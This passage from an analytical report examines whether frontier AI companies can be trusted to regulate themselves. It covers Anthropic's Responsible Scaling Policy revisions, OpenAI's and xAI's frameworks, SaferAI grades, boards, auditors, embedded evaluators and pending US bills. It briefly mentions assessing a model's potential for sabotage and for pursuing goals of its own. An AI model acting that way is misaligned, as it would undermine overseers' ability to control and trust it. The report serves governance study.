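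Later events could still start the loop. Staff who learn that executives disregarded a correct warning have less reason to give another, and the dismissal of three safety researchers in October gave them further reason for caution. But the idea that OpenAI now hears about fewer faults is an inference, and its researchers' objections had helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra only days before the dismissals.

The evidence that distrust helps is just as weak. Joe Benton, a sceptical researcher, moved from Anthropic to METR to work on checking AI companies, but nobody has yet shown that he or others like him found a fault that a more trusting person would have missed.

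Most of the evidence therefore comes from hospitals, gas platforms and airlines, and it supports the first hypothesis more firmly than the second. Fear of punishment reduces reporting in several settings, and in aviation the effect was large and quick. There is less direct evidence that distrust makes people check more, although the Columbia shuttle disaster shows what can happen when they check too little.

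### What a company could measure

To find out whether distrust is harming its safety work, an AI company could start with records it already has or could easily collect. Several of the measures below adapt advice the expert panel gave Boeing.

| Measure | Warning sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Faults that staff knew about but had not reported when an auditor found them | The share rises | Staff may not admit that they knew |
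| Concerns raised with a manager that enter a tracking system | Few do | Managers may record only the easy ones |
| Time until the person who reported a fault gets an answer | The answer comes after the launch | A quick answer may be an empty one |
| Pay, promotion and departures among people who reported faults | They do worse than similar colleagues | The numbers may be too small to compare |
| Reports in which people describe their own mistakes | The number falls | People may be making fewer mistakes |
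| Share of reports that are anonymous | It rises | A better anonymous form would also raise it |
| Reports from each team | One team reports almost nothing | Its work may be less risky |
| Unfavourable test results that reach the person approving a launch | Some arrive late or without their uncertainties | Testers may disagree about what is unfavourable |

The first measure comes closest to solving Edmondson's problem of separating errors from reports. Suppose an outside auditor finds 20 faults in a company's tests. Staff already knew about 12 of them and had reported three, a quarter of those they knew about. A year later, the auditor finds ten faults. Staff knew about eight of these and had reported six, or three-quarters. Anyone who counted only the reports would see them double and might think the company had become more dangerous, although the auditor found half as many faults.

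To get honest answers, the auditor would have to promise not to tell managers which employees had known about a fault and kept quiet. The company could also plant harmless faults in its test systems and count how many people report them. It should tell staff about this in advance, because people who discover a secret test of their honesty will have a new reason to distrust the company.

None of these measures should become a target. Managers who earn a bonus for receiving more reports will collect trivial ones, and those who earn it for having fewer incidents will discourage people from recording incidents. Boeing counted how many employees had completed its safety training but did not measure what they had learned. Product safety made up about 4% of its executives' annual bonuses for 2022.

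## Whether AI companies can be trusted to regulate themselves

Frontier AI companies mostly write their own safety rules. A company decides which abilities count as dangerous, runs the tests, interprets the results and chooses whether to release the model. California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but leaves most of the content to them. Employees who distrust their leaders therefore have to judge whether the company would keep a rule that had become expensive to follow.

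### When a company keeps a promise

Suppose a company has promised to finish a safety test before releasing a model. The test needs another month, and the delay would cost $100 million in sales. If the company skipped the test and the public found out, it would lose $1 billion in customers, investment and staff. A purely self-interested company keeps the promise only if

*C* < *p* × *L*

where *C* is the cost of keeping it, *p* is the chance of getting caught breaking it and *L* is the loss if caught. With these figures, the company runs the test only if the chance of getting caught is above 10%. If the delay cost $500 million, the chance would have to be above 50%. If it cost more than $1 billion, the company would skip the test even if it were certain to get caught.

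Employees who speak out raise the chance that a skipped test is discovered. Suppose outsiders alone have a 4% chance of discovering it, which is too low to deter the company. Ten employees also know, and each independently has a 1% chance of telling someone outside. The overall chance of discovery is then about 13%, which is high enough that the company runs the test. If the company frightens its employees enough to halve each one's chance of speaking, the overall chance falls to just under 9%, and the company skips the test. Intimidating a few employees can therefore make a company's promises to outsiders less credible.

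California's fine of up to $1 million for breaking a framework hardly changes this calculation, because the delay costs a hundred times as much. The law matters more because it protects some of the people who might report the breach.

The company could also openly weaken the promise instead of breaking it. If the bad publicity from doing so would cost $30 million, a self-interested company would weaken the promise rather than accept a delay costing $100 million, however likely its staff were to expose a breach. It would keep the promise only if that cost less than either weakening or breaking it.

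The model leaves out sincere commitment. Some leaders would run the test even if nobody could find out they had skipped it, because they don't want to hurt people. But sincere leaders may also break a promise with a clear conscience if they believe the world is safer with their company in front. The model also assumes that everyone can recognise a breach, which is hard when the promise was vague.

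### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic published the first frontier safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each required. Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put the safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund's analysis for the research organisation GovAI.

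The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers eight later versions. The most important changes were these:

| Version | What Anthropic added | What it removed or loosened | Its reason for loosening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; reports on capabilities and safeguards | Full tests every six months instead of every three | Frequent tests crowded out thorough ones |
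| 2.1, March 2025 | A threshold for helping state weapons programmes | A duty to define tests for the next safety level in advance | Capabilities do not fall into neat levels |
| 2.2, May 2025 | Nothing significant | Protection against model theft by sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Risk Reports every three to six months; a public list of safety goals | The commitment to pause | One company cannot keep the whole industry safe |
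| 3.2, April 2026 | More power for its Long-Term Benefit Trust over outside reviews | Nothing significant | Not applicable |
| 3.4, July 2026 | A duty to disclose when it redacts a public report | Unredacted reports go to at least 200 employees, not all staff with regular clearance | Some details are too sensitive to share widely as the company grows |

Version 3.4 was still the latest on 2 December 2026, according to Anthropic (2026).

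When Anthropic released version 2.0 of its policy, it admitted that it had sometimes fallen short of the original. It had finished its latest tests three days late, and some of them lacked basic techniques for drawing out what a model can do. Anthropic judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Few outsiders could have discovered them, so the admission counts in the company's favour. But Anthropic also responded to the missed deadline by doubling the time allowed.

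Version 3.0 was a much larger change. Anthropic moved its most demanding safeguards, such as protecting models from theft by foreign states, into a list of recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally", because a careful company that stopped would let less careful ones set the pace. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, so it dropped the promise before the promise had required it to pause.

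Williams and Freund report a second reason. Under the old policy, Anthropic had a motive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause. This was a real problem by early 2026. On 10 February, Anthropic said that its model Claude Opus 4.6 could not fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, but that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. If the model had crossed that threshold, the company would have had to explain how it had reduced the risks of the model pursuing goals of its own. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the threshold with a much higher one in version 3.0 of the policy. The company had voluntarily published a report on the model's potential for sabotage, so it was not simply hiding the risk. Even so, it raised the threshold just as a model was approaching it, which gives sceptical employees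 good reason to ask whether the argument for the change came before the need for it.

Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments. Some concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic. They point out that a footnote had long allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, and they would rather Anthropic be honest about its limits than make a promise it would not keep. But they fault Anthropic for letting people think the promise was firmer than it was.

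A weak promise that a company intends to keep is better than a strong one it expects to break. But employees who joined Anthropic because of the pause commitment had relied on the stronger version. In Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's terms, weakening the commitment damages trust in the leaders' integrity, even if their argument about competition is correct.

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The pause was better than the company's written commitment. However, it covers general release, and Amodei still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. Less than two weeks before the announcement, the Future of Life Institute had condemned Anthropic for racing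 towards AI that can build its own successors, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026).

### OpenAI's and xAI's frameworks

OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023 and replaced it in April 2025. The new version reduced four levels of risk to two, High and Critical, and required a report on whether a dangerous model's safeguards were good enough. OpenAI also stopped using the framework to track persuasion, the risk that a model could change people's beliefs on a large scale. It said it would handle that risk through its rules for users and model behavior.

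OpenAI also allowed itself to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risks had changed, to announce the adjustment, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the competitor's. These are sensible conditions, but OpenAI judges whether it has met them. If several companies adopt such clauses, one careless release could give all of them a reason to lower their standards.

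In August 2026, OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). When it rated Astra Critical on 1 September, OpenAI still linked to its April 2025 announcement of the framework. The old text had required OpenAI to slow Astra's development. Employees should check whether a new version would require the same for the next model rated Critical, and whether it covers testing inside the company, where the Hugging Face break-in began. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, describes safeguards for research and internal use as well as for public release, but this description is not a promise to keep them.

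xAI weakened its framework with much less explanation. In February 2025 it committed to having outside experts test its safeguards. By August, it said only that it "may" give outsiders unredacted versions of its publications, and it had replaced "would" with "may" in several other places. Stelling, Murray and colleagues, in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found no clear justification for these changes. They also note that xAI's draft had set specific capability thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4, which xAI had released in July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for cyberattacks.

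### Grading the written promises

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks of 12 companies for SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management. They based 65 criteria on practices in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas. Two researchers gave the initial scores, from 0% for no mention of a practice to 100% for an exemplary commitment, and two others reviewed them. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider".

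No company scored above 34%, and Cohere came last with 8%. The five frontier companies scored as follows:

| Company | Overall | Identifying risks | Analysing risks | Reducing risks | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% |
| Meta | 21% | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% |
| xAI | 16% | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% |
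| Median of all 12 | 18% | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% |

The researchers set a deliberately high standard, so a low score does not by itself show that a company is reckless. They calculated that a company that copied the best practice on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. The companies could therefore promise much more without inventing new practices. The gap was widest in governance, where they could borrow practices from banks and airlines.

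Anthropic scored 90% on speak-up culture. It had promised to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, to protect them from retaliation, and to send complaints about the executive responsible for it to the board. It had also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. OpenAI scored 25% because its framework mentioned a whistleblowing policy but included no promise to protect people from retaliation.

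Anthropic scored only 50% on risk culture, the criterion for how far a company makes attention to danger part of everyday work. The main evidence in its policy was compulsory training in information security. The chipmaker NVIDIA scored 75% for promising regular safety drills and interviews with engineers about early signs of trouble. The gap between Anthropic's two scores suggests that the company had described how to report a breach in much more detail than how to notice a danger.

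These grades assess companies' documents rather than their behaviour. xAI scored 75% on speak-up culture because its framework promised to protect whistleblowers. Devin Kim alleges that xAI dismissed him for his safety warnings the month after it published that framework. His claims remain unproven, but the score would be the same even if they were all true. Conversely, a company with good habits but a short framework would score badly.

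The scores have two other limitations. The researchers graded version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, so its 34% does not reflect the company's later decisions to drop the pause commitment and introduce Risk Reports. SaferAI had helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The researchers disclosed this and published their reasons for all 780 scores, so readers can check whether they were too generous.

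### Boards and the Long-Term Benefit Trust

Leaders cannot excuse themselves as easily if someone else can overrule them. Stelling and colleagues gave OpenAI 90% for board oversight because its board can reverse the company's decisions and has a Safety and Security Committee that can review them. They gave Anthropic 25% on the same criterion because its board had no dedicated risk committee, but 75% for having a second overseer, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company.

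The trust has gained power since then. Under version 3.4 of the Anthropic policy, it can demand an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers. Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, normally decide whether the risks are acceptable. If they justify going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that competitors already impose, both the board and the trust must approve the report. A veto is useful here because "our rivals would do it anyway" is the argument most likely to tempt a company in a race. But Anthropic only has to consult the trust about changes to the policy, so the board could remove the veto.

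Trustees also depend on the company for information, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023. Employees can help because at least 200 of them receive the unredacted Risk Report and can compare it with what they see at work and with the public version. If each of 200 people independently had a 1% chance of exposing a serious falsehood, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would do so. That is a strong deterrent, even though 200 is only about 4% of Anthropic's staff. It would be much weaker if Anthropic gave the report mainly to people unlikely to object.

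### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Anthropic commissions an outside review of its compliance about once a year, but the review covers only procedure, "not substantive outcomes". The auditor could confirm that Anthropic published a Risk Report on time and sent it to the trust, but would not have to check whether the report is right about the model's dangers.

Anthropic must get an outside review of the substance only when two conditions are both met: the model can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and the public report omits so much that a reader could not judge its conclusions. The reviewing organisation may have no financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers may have no close personal relationships with anyone there. Reviewers see everything except what Anthropic must withhold for legal reasons, and they can publish their disagreements as long as they protect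 confidential details. These rules clearly improve on the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues graded, none of which promised not to interfere with outside evaluators' findings. However, Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days and does not yet require reviewers to finish before the board and the trust consider the report.

An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). In the example of the skipped test, an annual auditor might read a document saying the test was finished, while an embedded evaluator could open the logs and ask the engineer responsible for it. Answering the evaluator honestly would be less risky for the engineer than leaking. But the evaluator would still need the company's permission to stay, unless a law guaranteed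 access.

Anthropic still judges for itself whether it has met most of its safety goals. In February 2026 it set a goal of building a system that finds ways around its biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. It declared success in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* on 6 October, almost three months early. Outsiders can confirm that Anthropic announced the goal in advance and declared success before the deadline, but they would need to see both the system's findings and those of the paid outsiders to confirm that it works as well as claimed.

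### The bills before Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, none of which had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of models and let the government block dangerous ones, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None would override stronger state laws.

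- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, sets no binding federal safety standards in its revised form.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require the government's approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for harm that their models unintentionally do to third parties. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

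The SAFE AI Act would do the most to help an employee who knows about a skipped test. The employee could tell an evaluator who had a legal right to be in the building, and the company would face liability if the model later caused harm. But most of the act's measures would not take effect for 18 months, and companies could release several new models in that time.

Under the MONITOR Act, a company that had skipped the test would need approval before releasing the model. If the regulator asked for the raw results, the company would have to produce them or lie to the government, which is far riskier than misleading the public. The FRONTIER Act would let the government step in, but without binding standards a company could argue that it had broken no rule.

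Anthropic circulated its own draft AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and evaluators would not need a licence. The draft would also override some state laws, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (October 2026). Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough".

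The draft would put the burden of proof on whoever suspects a danger, as NASA's managers did before the Columbia disaster. A regulator who suspects that a company skipped a test may be unable to prove that the model is dangerous without the results of that test. A court hearing would protect companies from arbitrary officials, but a law could offer that protection and still require the company to show its results first.

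Six weeks later, Amodei proposed legislation in an essay, calling for risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on AI that improves itself, and a slower pace for the industry. These measures would go well beyond most existing law. If Anthropic's lobbyists now support a bill that includes them, the essay is good evidence of sincerity. If they keep working for a version closer to the leaked draft, employees should give the lobbying more weight than the essay.

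### Speed, expertise and capture

Companies can change their rules much faster than legislatures can. Anthropic issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026 and revised its threshold for automated AI research in three of them, because it kept finding cases that the wording handled poorly. If a legislature had written the original threshold into law, correcting it might have taken years.

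Companies also know more about AI than governments do. In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) describe this gap and note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address general-purpose models. They argue that a government body receiving safety reports needs the ability to protect secrets, technical competence, the resources and authority to act, and independence. Legislation can grant authority immediately, but recruiting competent staff is harder when AI companies pay engineers so much more than governments do.

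Voluntary rules can also spread. Eleven companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic did, and legislators in California, New York and the EU then drew on them. Amodei calls this a "Race to the Top" and says recruits help drive it. When people join Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then become more interested in the practice. If he is right, employees can discourage companies from breaking promises by choosing where to work. But the low median score suggests that most companies copied the idea of a framework without the demanding parts. Williams and Freund worry that competitors will also copy the removal of the pause commitment.

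Self-regulation works best for inventing safeguards and for following rules that require little sacrifice. It is much less reliable when a rule would delay a valuable model, because the company then has the strongest motive to rewrite the rule and the power to do it. Legislators could let companies propose their own tests but require an outside body to approve any weakening of them. That body would have a few weeks to decide, so that the rules could still keep up with the technology.

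Outside bodies can also be captured and come to serve the companies they are supposed to check. An auditor wants to be hired again, a regulator may hope for a job at the company, and a trustee hears about the risks mostly from the people who want to launch. The need for expertise makes the problem worse, because the people who understand frontier models best have often worked for the companies that build them. Kolt, for example, did the work on safety reporting at Google DeepMind. That does not make the advice wrong, but experts with no ties to the industry are hard to find.

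Adding checks helps only if they fail for different reasons. If two evaluators each miss a skipped test 40% of the time and work independently, both will miss it only 16% of the time. If both rely on the same summary from the company, they will probably miss the same tests, and the chance that both miss one stays near 40%. At least one evaluator should work from raw logs and speak privately to the staff who ran the tests. Someone other than the company should pay that evaluator, and the company should have no power to end the contract after a bad report.
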